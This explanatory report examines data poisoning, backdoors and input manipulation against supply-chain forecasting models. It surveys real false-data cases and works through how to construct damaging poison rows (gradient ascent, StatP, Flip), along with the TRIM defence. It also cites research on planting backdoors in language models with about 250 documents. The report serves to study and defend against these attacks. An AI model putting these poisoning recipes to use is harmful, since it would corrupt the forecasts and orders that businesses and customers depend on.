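# Data poisoning and model tampering in supply-chain forecasting and logistics systems

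## How supply-chain models use data, and what an attacker can change

Supply-chain forecasting estimates future demand, arrival times and delivery volumes so that a company can decide how much to buy, where to store it and how to move it from suppliers to customers. Many companies now use machine-learning models to make these estimates. The models learn rules from past data, so anyone who can change that data can change the rules they learn.

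In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data used to train a supply-chain model, so that the model learns something false. In model tampering, the attacker directly changes the model's file, its training updates or its parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its forecasts. In input manipulation, the attacker falsifies the data that a trained model uses to make a forecast. Few researchers have tried any of these attacks on a supply-chain model, so much of the evidence comes from experiments on traffic, electricity and weather forecasting.

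### From a sales record to an order

A supermarket that orders tinned soup once a week records sales at its tills, gets prices and the promotion calendar from its own staff, and buys a weather forecast from another company. Data bought or collected from another organisation is called an outside feed. Petropoulos, Akkermans and colleagues (2025), in *Operations & Supply Chain Management*, similarly distinguish internal predictors, such as promotions and prices, from external ones, such as competitors' conditions. A company can state the future values of internal predictors accurately because it sets them, while external predictors are harder to forecast. The distinction also matters for security because the supermarket controls what goes into its promotion calendar but not what goes into the weather feed.

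Companies then clean the data by matching product codes, aligning dates and deciding how to handle gaps. In *A collaborative analytics framework for artificial intelligence-based demand forecasting in supply chains* (2026), Weisz, Herold and colleagues worked with 36 months of records on 87 products from a Central European grocery retailer and a snack manufacturer. The two companies had to agree on product identifiers and date formats before any model could use the combined data. According to Ocado's *Forecasting the future* (2025), the neural networks that this British online grocer runs for itself and other retailers do not need manually cleaned data. Skipping manual cleaning saves labour, but it also removes a person who might have noticed odd data.

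The cleaned data form a table with one row for each past week, showing the facts available beforehand and the number of tins sold. A training algorithm searches for the parameters that would have predicted those past sales with the least error, and the supermarket saves the resulting model as a file. Every week a program loads the model, gives it the latest sales and what the supermarket expects of the coming week, and gets back a forecast, say 100 tins. An ordering rule then sets the purchase at roughly the forecast plus a reserve, minus the stock on hand. Customers buy the soup, and the new till records are added to the table for the next round of training.

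Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) point out in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* that retailers order store stock daily, plan promotions in blocks of six to twelve weeks and review supplier terms over 26 or 52 weeks, and that all of these decisions depend on the same demand. A corrupted sales history can therefore spoil several of them at once.

Companies differ widely in how often a person looks at a forecast before it becomes an order. *From Supplier to Doorstep* (Rianne and Kapcak, 2026) describes how operations staff at Picnic, a Dutch online supermarket, review forecasts of delivery volumes and adjust them for things like local events. Such adjustments are common across the field, but Petropoulos and colleagues note that they usually raise the forecast and often make it worse, so human review is a weaker filter than it sounds. Ocado lets planners override its forecasts, but it produces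 more than 70 million of them a day and reports that up to 98% of stock is on automatic order. At that volume, most forecasts presumably reach the ordering rule without anyone reading them.

Tills record sales, which can be lower than demand. If 100 customers each want a tin of soup and the shelf holds 60, the till records 60 sales. Rianne and Kapcak describe this problem for Picnic's deliveries, where the history contains only the orders that past capacity allowed. Picnic's models therefore first estimate what demand would have been without the limit. If a company skips this correction, a falsely low forecast leads to a small order, the small order caps sales, and accurate till records then seem to confirm the forecast.

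### The models in use

Most supply-chain forecasting in 2025 and 2026 uses four families of model. A linear model assigns a weight to each input, such as price or temperature, choosing the weights that give the smallest error on past weeks. An autoregressive model does the same with the product's own recent sales as inputs; ARIMA, the best-known version, also uses its own past errors. Gradient-boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, which split the data on questions such as "is there a promotion?" or "is it below 10 degrees?" The algorithm adds one tree at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A neural network learns by adjusting thousands or millions of parameters in small steps, each of which reduces the error on some training examples.

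A pretrained time-series model is a neural network trained on a large collection of other series. It can forecast a new series from that series' recent history without further training. Amazon's Chronos-2 is a current example (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026). It has 120 million parameters and reads up to 8,192 past time steps, along with promotions or weather forecasts if the user has them. It infers how the series relate to one another from that history when it makes the forecast.

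Nobody appears to have counted how many companies use each family of forecasting methods, and the evidence consists of scattered case reports and vendors' statements. Simple methods are still in use. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, describe the live forecast at Field Nation, a marketplace for technicians' services, which takes last year's figure for the same month and adjusts it for recent momentum. Enterprise software has included this method for decades. It ranked second of nineteen methods at forecasting the whole market and twenty-third of twenty-five for individual customers. Field Nation sells services, not goods, but the snack manufacturer that Weisz and colleagues studied also relied on a traditional statistical forecast.

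The usual upgrade for forecasting retail sales is gradient-boosted trees, which Iyer and Dabbeeru call "the proven method". The leading entries in M5, a competition to forecast Walmart's sales, used LightGBM, a popular program of this type. In *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (2025), LightGBM and XGBoost, a similar program, beat neural networks in most scenarios and trained much faster.

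Some of the largest and most automated operations have moved to neural networks. Picnic began with boosted trees and switched its core forecasts to a neural network, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, after the trees failed to adapt to the sudden change in shopping habits during COVID-19. Ocado trains one network on the sales of several retailers. Amazon uses a transformer, a type of neural network, in its buying and stock-placement systems, according to Inside Retail's *Inside Amazon's algorithm for smarter inventory and demand planning* (2025).

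Most of the evidence that companies use pretrained models comes from the companies that make them. Jain and Sen (2026), who work for Google, report in *TimesFM-3* that retailers and manufacturers have adopted the kind of model Google publishes. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells demand forecasts that combine several models, including its own pretrained model. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, predicted that 70% of large organisations would adopt AI-based demand forecasting by 2030. This prediction doesn't count current users, but it implies that a good share of large companies had not yet adopted such forecasting in 2025. An attack that works only on neural networks therefore threatens companies like Picnic and Ocado, but a large number of others are probably unaffected.

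### Where the attacks act

The table follows the soup order again and marks what an attacker could change at each step.

| Step | What an attacker could change | Kind of attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting sales and outside feeds | Past records that will enter training | Data poisoning |
| Cleaning | Product codes, or which rows survive | Data poisoning |
| Training | The training code, or updates from a partner who trains the model jointly | Model tampering |
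| Storing the model | The parameters in the saved file | Model tampering |
| Forecasting | The latest sales, or next week's weather | Input manipulation |
| Ordering | The rule or the purchase itself | Ordinary computer intrusion or fraud |

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the standard classification of attacks, which sorts them partly by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training, while input manipulation, which NIST calls evasion, happens after deployment. This division suits image recognition, where a doctored photograph shown to a finished model does not normally become a training example.

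In forecasting it leaks. Suppose the soup model is autoregressive and has learned this rule:

forecast = 20 + 0.5 × last week's sales + 0.3 × sales the week before

With true sales of 100 in both weeks, the forecast is 100. If an attacker changes last week's figure to 140, the forecast rises to 120, even though the model is working correctly. A week later, with true sales again at 100, the false figure has moved into the last term and the forecast is 112. After that, the input manipulation no longer affects the forecast. But the 140 is still in the records, and when the supermarket next trains the model, the figure appears in three rows of the table: as the outcome in one, as last week's sales in the next, and as sales from the week before in the one after that. The attacker has therefore poisoned the training data without any extra effort. One bad week among a hundred will usually shift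 the parameters only slightly, but false figures repeated over months can shift them more.

With a pretrained model, the distinction between training data and input data nearly disappears. Chronos-2 keeps its parameters fixed and infers patterns from the history it receives, so a run of false values in that history has much the same effect as bad training examples, without any training. The model also shares information between series that the user has grouped together, and Ansari and colleagues attribute part of its accuracy to this sharing. If bread and soup are grouped, false sales figures for bread could in principle change the forecast for soup.

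The attacker's options also depend on which columns they can change. An attacker who can falsify sales figures controls the outcome the model is learning to predict. With access only to the weather feed, an attacker can change an input but not the sales figures, a restriction that Vassilev and colleagues call a label limit. Attacks under this restriction are generally harder, but they are the ones an outside supplier of weather data could try.

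### What the attacker wants and knows

An availability attack aims to make a model perform worse overall. An attacker might scramble the supermarket's sales history so that forecasts go wrong across the whole shop, leaving some shelves empty and others full of spoiling food. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, calls this kind of poisoning "indiscriminate".

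A targeted attack changes the forecast for chosen products, places or dates and leaves the rest alone. For example, a competitor might want a supermarket chain to run out of soup in one city during a cold week in January. The forecasts for bread, for other cities and for the rest of the year stay as accurate as before, so the average error that the chain monitors barely changes.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. In forecasting, the trigger is a short pattern in recent values, and the target pattern is the false forecast it is meant to produce. For example, the soup model might forecast normally until daily sales in one store run 31, 17, 31, 17, and then predict triple demand for the following week. A soup supplier who knew the trigger could bring about a large order by sending someone to buy the right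 number of tins each day.

In Vassilev and colleagues' classification, backdoors are the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the inputs the model later receives. This is hard to achieve with images but easier in forecasting, because someone with lasting access to a sales record or an outside feed controls both.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no inside knowledge and may see only the model's inputs and outputs. Most published black-box poisoning attacks therefore use a substitute model, as Cinà and colleagues explain. The attacker collects similar data, trains the substitute on it, works out the attack there and then uses it on the real model, often successfully.

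Gray-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks, and commercial forecasting offers many opportunities for them. A supplier sees the supermarket's orders every week, and these roughly reflect its forecasts. Anyone can download Chronos-2, so if the supermarket uses it unchanged, an attacker can have the exact parameters and lack only the supermarket's own records. White-box results are best treated as the worst case.

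### Bad data without an attacker

Most false numbers in a company's records come from accidents, such as a till scanning the wrong code or an import running twice, rather than from attacks. Correct data can also mislead. For example, a manufacturer's shipment records reflect the retailer's batching and stock policies as well as what shoppers bought. Weisz and colleagues found that, on a common benchmark, an XGBoost model with access to the retailer's warehouse data had 21.2% less total error than the same kind of model with only the manufacturer's shipments. Companies take in one another's data to get gains of this size.

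Vassilev and colleagues leave such accidental flaws out of their classification, which covers only deliberate interference. Both can do identical damage to a forecast, but only an attacker can choose the product, the week and the size of the change, and keep each change below the level that triggers an alarm. A check that catches nearly all accidental errors may therefore catch few deliberate changes.

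### Two meanings of "supply-chain attack"

Vassilev and colleagues use "supply-chain attack" to mean that a supplier of model technology may have added malicious code to a model before the customer received it. In computer security, "supply chain" usually doesn't refer to the movement of physical goods. What is at risk in these attacks is the datasets, code libraries, pretrained models and services from which a company builds a model, which can more plainly be called the model sources.

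The supermarket could get its model in any of the three ways that Cinà and colleagues distinguish. It could train one from scratch on data it has collected, download a pretrained model and adapt it, or hire an outside firm to do the whole job. In the first case, an attacker can poison the collected data. In the second, the downloaded file may already contain a backdoor. In the third, the outside firm controls everything except the data the supermarket supplies and any test the supermarket runs on the finished model.

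In practice, companies combine these arrangements. An outside forecasting firm in Vienna built the snack manufacturer's models using the retailer's records. Ocado's shared network applies what it learns from one retailer to others. This helps new clients with no sales history, but it also means that false sales records from one retailer could affect another's orders.

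## Who can put false data into a commercial feed

A company that buys outside data depends on thermometers, ship radios, phones and trading partners that it doesn't control. People have falsified data from most of these sources, usually to win a bet, evade sanctions or get a larger share of scarce stock. Almost none of the documented cases were aimed at a forecasting model.

### Weather readings

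Météo-France, the French national weather service, runs a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, the station's temperature readings jumped by about 4 and 5 degrees, and each jump set the day's high. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, was using this station to settle bets on the highest temperature in Paris. According to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, gamblers staked about $1.4 million across the two days, with more than double the usual volume on each.

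The second jump was stranger because the temperature had already peaked at 18.8 degrees in the late afternoon and was falling when the readings climbed from 16.9 to 21.9 in 12 minutes, while humidity dropped sharply. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that the day's high would not be 18 degrees. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, puts the winnings on 6 April at $14,000, while Clubic, a French technology site, puts them at $16,500.

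Outsiders quickly noticed both jumps. Members of Infoclimat, an association of weather enthusiasts, reported them to Météo-France, as did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies insurance policies that pay out on weather readings at the airport. Clubic reported that other stations had recorded nothing similar on 6 April. It also reported that the sensor was easy to reach, since it stood beside a public road behind a one-metre fence, with no camera pointing at it. A padlock appeared on the shelter afterwards. Investigators have not confirmed any cause, though the popular theory is that somebody used a battery-powered hairdryer.

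Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data system. DL News quotes the agency as basing the complaint on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and on the sensor data. Polymarket moved its Paris bets to the station at Le Bourget airport on 19 April. The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator, ANJ. The notice also announced that ANJ had ordered internet providers to block Polymarket. Polymarket says it is in dialogue with the prosecutor's unit. Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026) reports that, according to Météo-France, the investigation was still open at the end of August.

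If someone did heat the sensor, the target was a bet that depended on a single thermometer, not a model. A supermarket that used the same station would have suffered very little. If its soup model took the daily maximum as an input, the figure for 15 April would have been 3.1 degrees too high, which might have affected one day's order in nearby stores. If the model took the daily average, a false rise of 5 degrees lasting a quarter of an hour would have raised that average by about 0.05 degrees. In training, the false reading would be one row among hundreds. To teach the model a false link between warmth and soup sales, the attacker would have to heat the sensor many times without Infoclimat's members noticing.

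Most commercial weather feeds combine many stations, which limits the effect of one false reading but increases the number of people who can submit readings. The Weather Company, which runs weather.com, takes observations from governments and from more than 400,000 personal weather stations. Anyone who buys a consumer station can in principle join a network of this kind. According to Claims Journal, the company compares each reading with nearby stations and weather models, and screens out physically implausible values. These checks should catch a jump of 5 degrees in 12 minutes, but they would probably pass a station that always reads half a degree too warm, because many stations that nobody has tampered with do the same in sunny back gardens.

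### Vessel positions

Importers and freight companies predict arrival times from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), in which each ship broadcasts its identity and position by radio. Coastal stations and satellites pick up the broadcasts, and data companies sell the combined tracks. The position normally comes from the ship's GPS receiver, and the identity is whatever someone has typed into the equipment. AIS has no built-in way to check who sent a message.

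People can falsify ship-tracking data in several ways. A crew can enter a false identity. Someone with a transmitter can jam the satellite navigation signal, so that receivers lose their position, or spoof it, so that they calculate a false one. An attacker can also invent a whole ship. Balduzzi, Pasta and Wilhoit (2014), in *A Security Evaluation of AIS Automated Identification System*, generated false AIS messages with a software-controlled radio. They also fed data to online tracking services, where a fictional vessel followed a course that spelled "PWNED", hackers' slang for "beaten". A hobbyist can obtain the equipment for this, whereas jamming a whole strait for months usually requires armed forces.

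By 2026, interference had become routine. A witness told a UK parliamentary hearing that jamming had affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). Windward, an Israeli vessel-tracking and risk-checking company, counted an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day worldwide between July and September. PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* adds that these incidents affected 124,235 different vessels, 11.7% more than in the previous quarter.

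PortNews' *Windward flags 1.24m false ship-to-ship meetings in bunker compliance warning* summarises another Windward analysis, which found that 393 of the 642 passages through the Strait of Hormuz in AIS data for August 2026 had never happened. They came from positions that jamming had corrupted. When Windward measured traffic independently, it was only 1.2% lower during jamming than in quiet periods. In the second quarter of the year, false positions also produced 1.24 million apparent meetings between ships.

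A company that trains an arrival-time model on raw tracks from August would therefore be using more false passages than real ones for that strait. A model that estimates congestion from ship counts would receive a similar mixture every day as live input. Whether this happens depends on the data supplier, since firms such as Windward sell the service of filtering out false tracks. Windward has an interest in describing the problem as large, but the parliamentary evidence also suggests that it is.

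None of this interference was aimed at a forecasting model. Armed forces jam satellite signals to stop drones and missiles, and the jamming also affects merchant ships nearby. Some owners falsify AIS data to get past compliance checks. In the second quarter, Windward identified 275 tankers broadcasting the flag of a fraudulent registry, and Western sanctions covered about 90% of the tankers that used such registries. In at least one reported case, a false position led a compliance check to flag a tanker wrongly. The tanker appeared to jump from Fujairah, in the United Arab Emirates, to the Iranian island of Kharg, and its owner's bank transactions were frozen for 45 days. Newsinfo's *Суда внезапно оказались под подозрением* attributes this account to the head of Privateer, a satellite-data company. It is weaker evidence than the traffic counts, but it is one of the few cases in which someone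 has described a commercial loss from a false position.

### Road traffic

Delivery companies plan routes with travel times from services such as Google Maps, which estimates traffic speed from phones on the road. Anyone carrying a phone with the right settings contributes to the estimate.

In February 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published *Google Maps Hacks*, a video in which he pulls a handcart of 99 second-hand smartphones, all running Google Maps, down nearly empty streets at walking pace. Google Maps turned the streets from green to red, the colour for heavy traffic, which would lead its navigation to route drivers elsewhere. Google replied that its software could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but that it hadn't "quite cracked" travelling by wagon.

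An attacker doesn't need real phones. Wang, Wang and colleagues wrote software that posed as phones running Waze, a navigation app owned by Google (*Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, 2016). The simulated phones reported false movements, which made Waze show traffic jams that did not exist. Drivers can also report hazards by hand. The Washington Post reported in 2016 that a resident of a Maryland suburb had entered fake crashes on Waze to keep commuters off a quiet street, which worked until Waze noticed.

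These cases are closer to an attack on a model than the weather and shipping cases are. Weckert and Wang's group both set out to mislead a system that estimates traffic from phone signals, which is input manipulation. They targeted the live estimate, and nobody has connected either experiment with a late delivery. Google also predicts traffic from past speeds on each road, so false readings could reach its training data if its filters let them through. One afternoon with a handcart would have little effect among years of records for that street. Someone who sent false readings every weekday at five o'clock could have a larger effect, but Google would have many more chances to notice.

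### Page views, bots and fake orders

Online shops record searches, page views and baskets, which can show demand building before customers pay. Some companies feed these counts to their forecasting models. Anyone with a browser can add to the counts, and a program can do so continuously. Imperva, a company that sells protection against bots, estimated in its *Bad Bot Report* (2025) that automated programs generated 51% of web traffic in 2024. Most of those programs were run for purposes other than distorting forecasts, such as copying prices or testing stolen passwords, but a simple count of page views includes their visits too.

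A bot can also lower recorded demand by putting goods in its basket and never paying for them. OWASP, a non-profit group for software security, calls this "denial of inventory". Real customers see that the product is out of stock and leave. The shop's sales record is accurate but understates demand, as it does when a shelf runs empty. The attack costs very little because the bot buys nothing.

Fake purchases cost more but leave a more convincing record. Sellers on Chinese marketplaces have long paid people to "buy" their goods, because a seller with many sales and good reviews appears higher in search results. The seller refunds the buyer and often posts an empty parcel to create a delivery record as well. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *E-Commerce Reputation Manipulation*, monitored five websites where sellers arranged such purchases. In two months they found more than 11,000 sellers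 offering at least 219,165 fake-purchase tasks. The websites earned about 21 cents per task, on top of whatever the sellers paid the buyers. The marketplaces detected and penalised only 2.2% of the sellers who used these services.

A seller who places false orders is deliberately attacking the algorithm that ranks search results, but demand forecasts could suffer as a side effect. Each false order has a payment, a buyer and a tracking number, so a marketplace or market-research firm that trains its forecast on completed sales will include the order unless its fraud team finds it first. The seller knows which sales are false and can ignore them when ordering more stock.

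Competitors also have a motive to send fake orders. In 2016 Uber sued its Indian rival Ola, alleging that Ola's people had used more than 93,000 false accounts to book over 400,000 rides and then cancel them. Ola denied the allegation. According to Uber, the bookings wasted drivers' time and led many of them to leave its service. A forecasting model trained on ride requests would have overestimated demand, while the training data for a model based on completed rides would have excluded the false bookings.

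### Partners who inflate their orders

A supplier cannot treat its customers as intruders, and their orders are often its main data about demand. During a shortage, customers have a good reason to exaggerate their orders.

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) analysed this behaviour in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, where they call it the rationing game. Suppose that a chip maker has 1,000 chips and two customers who need 800 each. It divides what it has in proportion to the orders it receives:

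customer's share = 1,000 × customer's order ÷ total orders

If both customers order 800 chips, each gets 500. If one orders 1,600 while the other still orders 800, the first gets 667 and the second gets 333. The second customer soon orders 1,600 as well. Each then gets 500 again, but the chip maker now sees orders for 3,200 chips when the real need is 1,600. Once the shortage ends, the customers cancel the surplus. By then, the false demand may have grown further along the chain, because each company bases its orders on the ones it receives.

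Inflating an order costs a customer nothing if it can cancel for free. The supplier can compare the order with the customer's past purchases, but a customer whose business is growing looks much the same as one who is exaggerating. Some suppliers track how reliable each customer's forecasts are. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) examines a maker of chip-factory equipment that was slower to fill orders from customers who often changed or cancelled their forecasts. Those customers inflated their forecasts more when deliveries were slow.

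Memory chips were already a standard example of the rationing game in the 1990s. Computer makers had raised their orders in the 1980s because they expected a shortage, not because they were using more chips. The 2026 shortage recreated the conditions for it. Micron, one of the three largest manufacturers, told investors in December 2025 that it could supply only half to two-thirds of what several key customers wanted. A customer who expects to receive half of an order has a reason to order double. But Micron's figure doesn't show how many customers did so, because purchase orders combine real need and padding in one quantity.

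Older cases give a better idea of the harm. In 2001 Cisco, which makes networking equipment, wrote off about $2.25 billion of surplus stock. Customers facing long waits had placed duplicate orders with Cisco and its competitors, and Cisco had mistaken much of the duplication for real demand. The telecoms crash would have hurt Cisco anyway, so the duplicate orders caused only part of the loss.

False data reaches training more reliably through a manufacturer's order history than through any other feed considered here, because the order history is the series that the manufacturer's model learns to predict. Inflated orders stay in it unless someone subtracts the cancellations. Customers inflate their orders to influence how the manufacturer divides its stock, and most probably do not realize that they are also poisoning a model.

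### Scraped data and expired web addresses

Companies collect some training data from the open web, including competitors' prices, product reviews, event calendars and news. The people who run those websites can change what a scraper finds, and new people sometimes take over a site.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied large public image datasets. To save space and avoid copyright trouble, publishers of these datasets often distribute a list of web addresses and captions instead of the pictures. Users then download the pictures, sometimes years later, when some of the domain names have expired and are for sale. Anyone who buys one of these domains can put any picture at the old address, and every later user will download it with the original caption. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought enough domains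 to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used image datasets. They bought some expired domains and saw that people were still downloading from them, but served no harmful images.

Their other attack exploits the regular schedule on which Wikipedia's operator publishes copies of the site, which many developers use to train models. Volunteers usually remove vandalism, but an edit made just before the operator makes a copy stays in that copy even if a volunteer deletes it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could use this method to get false text into 6.5% of the articles in one copy.

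Poisoning even a hundredth of one per cent of a training set may do harm. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of several sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters. A larger training set did not weaken the attack. Both groups were attacking models, or preparing to, but these were models of images and text, so the figure of 250 may not carry over to sales histories.

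Buying expired domains also works less well against forecasting datasets. Publishers of time-series data usually distribute the numbers themselves rather than links to them, so there is no old address to buy. Pages that a company visits repeatedly are more vulnerable. If a retailer collects concert dates from a town's events website and the domain lapses, the new owner can list a fake festival for next weekend. The retailer's program will record it as a real event and later use it as training data. Something similar has happened with software. In 2024 a company bought polyfill.io, a domain from which more than 100,000 websites were loading code, and the domain began to deliver malicious code to their visitors.

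False data could also enter pretrained forecasting models through Wikipedia page views. Amazon trained the original version of Chronos partly on the daily page views of 100,000 Wikipedia articles, and anyone can add views by opening an article. However, this looks like a poor way to change orders for a particular product, because Wikipedia's operator tries to separate automated visits from human ones and any single series is a tiny part of the training data.

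### Accounts at data and planning vendors

An attacker who logs in to a vendor's system with a real customer's password can submit false records without having to fool any sensor. The records arrive through the proper channel and pass the checks that confirm who sent them.

In 2024 criminals used stolen passwords to enter customers' accounts at Snowflake, a company that stores and processes data for other businesses. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, reported that it and Snowflake had notified about 165 organisations. The accounts Mandiant traced had no second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, and some of the passwords had been stolen years before. The criminals copied data and demanded money, but no one reported altered records. Whether they could have altered any depends on each account's permissions, but if a company keeps its sales history in such an account, the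 same password protects the data used to train its forecasting model.

In the freight industry, criminals have entered false data through stolen accounts. Brokers advertise loads on online marketplaces called load boards, and trucking companies bid for them. In *Remote access, real cargo* (2025), the security company Proofpoint describes criminals who took over brokers' accounts and advertised loads that did not exist. When a trucking company answered, the criminals sent a link that installed remote-control software on its computers. They then used the company's name to bid for real loads and stole the goods. The thieves wanted the cargo, but their adverts are also false data for any firm that forecasts freight demand by counting load-board adverts.

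Blue Yonder sells forecasting, warehouse and planning software to large retailers and manufacturers. In November 2024, a ransomware attack disrupted the services it hosts for customers. The British supermarket chain Morrisons had to use a backup system for its fresh-food warehouses, and some products ran short in its shops. There is no report that the attackers tampered with forecasts, but such an outage can still distort the sales history, because empty shelves look like low demand unless the company corrects for them.

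## Poisoning the records a demand model is fitted to

The damage from false training records depends on how far they move the model's parameters. Researchers have studied this mostly in linear regression. Few of their experiments used sales data, but the arithmetic is the same for sales, house prices or doses of medicine.

### The attacker's problem

An attacker who adds rows to a training table has to work out how the company's training program will react to them. Researchers write this as two optimisation problems, one nested inside the other. Let D stand for the clean rows, P for the false rows and w for the model's parameters. The company solves the inner problem, without knowing that some of its rows are false:

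w(P) = the w that gives the smallest squared error on D and P together

The attacker solves the outer problem:

best P = the permitted P for which w(P) gives the largest error on clean data

"Permitted" covers limits such as how many rows the attacker can add and which values the company would accept. In a targeted attack, the outer problem includes only the error at the target, such as soup in one city in a cold week. The problems are nested because w depends on P, so the attacker has to refit the model, or estimate the result of refitting it, to see the effect of each change to P.

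A small example shows how much two rows can do. Suppose a supermarket sells a new soup only from promotional displays and uses this model:

weekly sales = w × number of displays

It has records for 50 weeks, each with one display and 100 tins sold. For a model of this form, the best w is the sum of displays × sales divided by the sum of the squared displays. That is 5,000 ÷ 50, or 100 tins per display.

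The attacker adds two rows, each with five displays and no sales. The top of the fraction stays at 5,000, but each false row adds 25 to the bottom, so w falls to 5,000 ÷ 100, or 50. The supermarket will forecast half its real demand, although fewer than 4% of the rows are false. Overwriting two true rows instead would cut w to 49.0, so it makes little difference whether the attacker can add records or only edit them.

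The false rows have a large effect because a row's influence on w grows with the square of its input. A simple range check in the supermarket's software, capping the number of displays at one, would remove more than nine-tenths of the damage. The same two rows would then add only 2 to the denominator, and w would fall only to 5,000 ÷ 52, or 96.2.

Without a range check, an attacker can cut w to 50.5 with a single row that records seven displays and no sales. If the supermarket had 50,000 clean rows, one row could still halve w, but it would have to claim 224 displays. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* reports more generally that an attacker can steer regression models to chosen parameters even as the poisoned share approaches zero, whereas most classifiers, which sort things into categories, can be steered this way only above some threshold share.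 *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one row can even plant a backdoor in a linear regression, but does not examine whether anyone would notice the row.

When the data has dozens of columns, attackers can't find the most damaging false rows by hand, so they usually use gradient ascent. The attacker calculates which small change to a false row would raise the error fastest, makes it, refits the model and repeats until the error stops rising. In the soup example, changing one false row from five displays to six lowers w from 50 to 45.0, so the attacker would keep adding displays until the row reached the permitted limit.

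### What the attacks achieved

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. It used 1,400 records from each of three public datasets, which covered doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on personal loans, and house prices. False rows made up 4% to 20% of the training data. Earlier gradient attacks, designed for classifiers, adjusted only a false row's inputs. Jagielski's group also adjusted its outcome, which usually did more damage.

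In the worst case, the mean squared error (the average of the squared gaps between prediction and truth) rose to 155.7 times its level without poisoning, which means the typical prediction was about 12 times as far off. With 20% of the rows false, the median change in a patient's predicted warfarin dose was 139% under LASSO, a common form of linear regression. With 8% false, half the patients still had their predicted doses changed by 75% or more.

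The damage varied a lot between datasets. The attacks made less difference to predictions of loan rates, which did not follow a linear pattern closely even before the poisoning. Weekly sales of one product in one shop are also noisy, so the 155.7 figure is probably a poor guide to the effect on a sales forecast.

These attackers knew the training data and the algorithm. Jagielski and colleagues also prepared false rows on a substitute dataset, and these usually did about as much damage to the real model, although in one case the resulting error was less than half as large. A cruder attack, StatP, needs only the columns' means and covariance and the ability to query the model. It places false rows at the extremes of the permitted range. StatP took about a tenth of a second on the house-price data, compared with more than five minutes for gradient ascent, but it usually did somewhat less damage.

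StatP had little effect on neural networks. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) used it to make 10% of the rows false, and a network's mean squared error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. The false rows lay in corners of the data with few true records, so the network could fit them without changing its predictions elsewhere.

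Their own attack, Flip, keeps the inputs of a realistic record and moves its outcome to the other end of the permitted range. In the soup table, it might copy a normal week and record no sales. Because the true and false weeks have identical inputs, the model cannot fit both, and its prediction falls somewhere between the two sales figures. The attacker needs a similar dataset but no knowledge of the model.

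Müller and colleagues tried Flip on 26 datasets and seven types of model, three of them nonlinear. With 4% of the rows false, the mean squared error of most models doubled. On the warfarin data, 2% raised the median model's mean absolute error (the average size of its errors, ignoring their sign) from 8.49 to 11.07. Fifty-nine contributors supplied that dataset, so the average contributor's share was slightly under 2%. A manufacturer that pools sales records from 50 retailers gives each of them about the same opportunity to poison its model.

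### Refitting on the rows that agree

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence called TRIM, short for trimmed regression. The company first estimates how many of its rows are clean, and TRIM fits the model to a random selection of that many rows. It then calculates the error for every row in the table, keeps the same number of rows, this time those with the smallest errors, and refits the model to them. It repeats these steps until the error on the rows it keeps stops changing.

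In the soup table, TRIM keeps 50 of the 52 rows. If its first selection includes both false rows and 48 true ones, w is 49.0. The model then misses each true row by 51 tins and each false row by 245, because it predicts 245 tins where the false rows record none. So TRIM drops the two false rows, fits the model to the 50 true ones and gets w = 100 again.

TRIM did nearly as well in the experiments. It kept the mean squared error within 1% of its level without poisoning on all three datasets, and took about 0.02 seconds on the house-price data. Older methods for dealing with outliers did much worse. One of them, Huber regression, makes the penalty for a row grow more slowly once its error is large. On one poisoned house-price model, Huber regression made the error 3.28 times as large as with no defence.

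Yet Huber regression was among the models that best resisted Flip. On the warfarin data, its mean absolute error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. This is probably because Huber regression limits the influence of a false outcome but not the added influence of an extreme input. Flip uses ordinary inputs, while gradient ascent can move inputs to the edge of the permitted range. Jagielski's group also poisoned a larger share of the rows.

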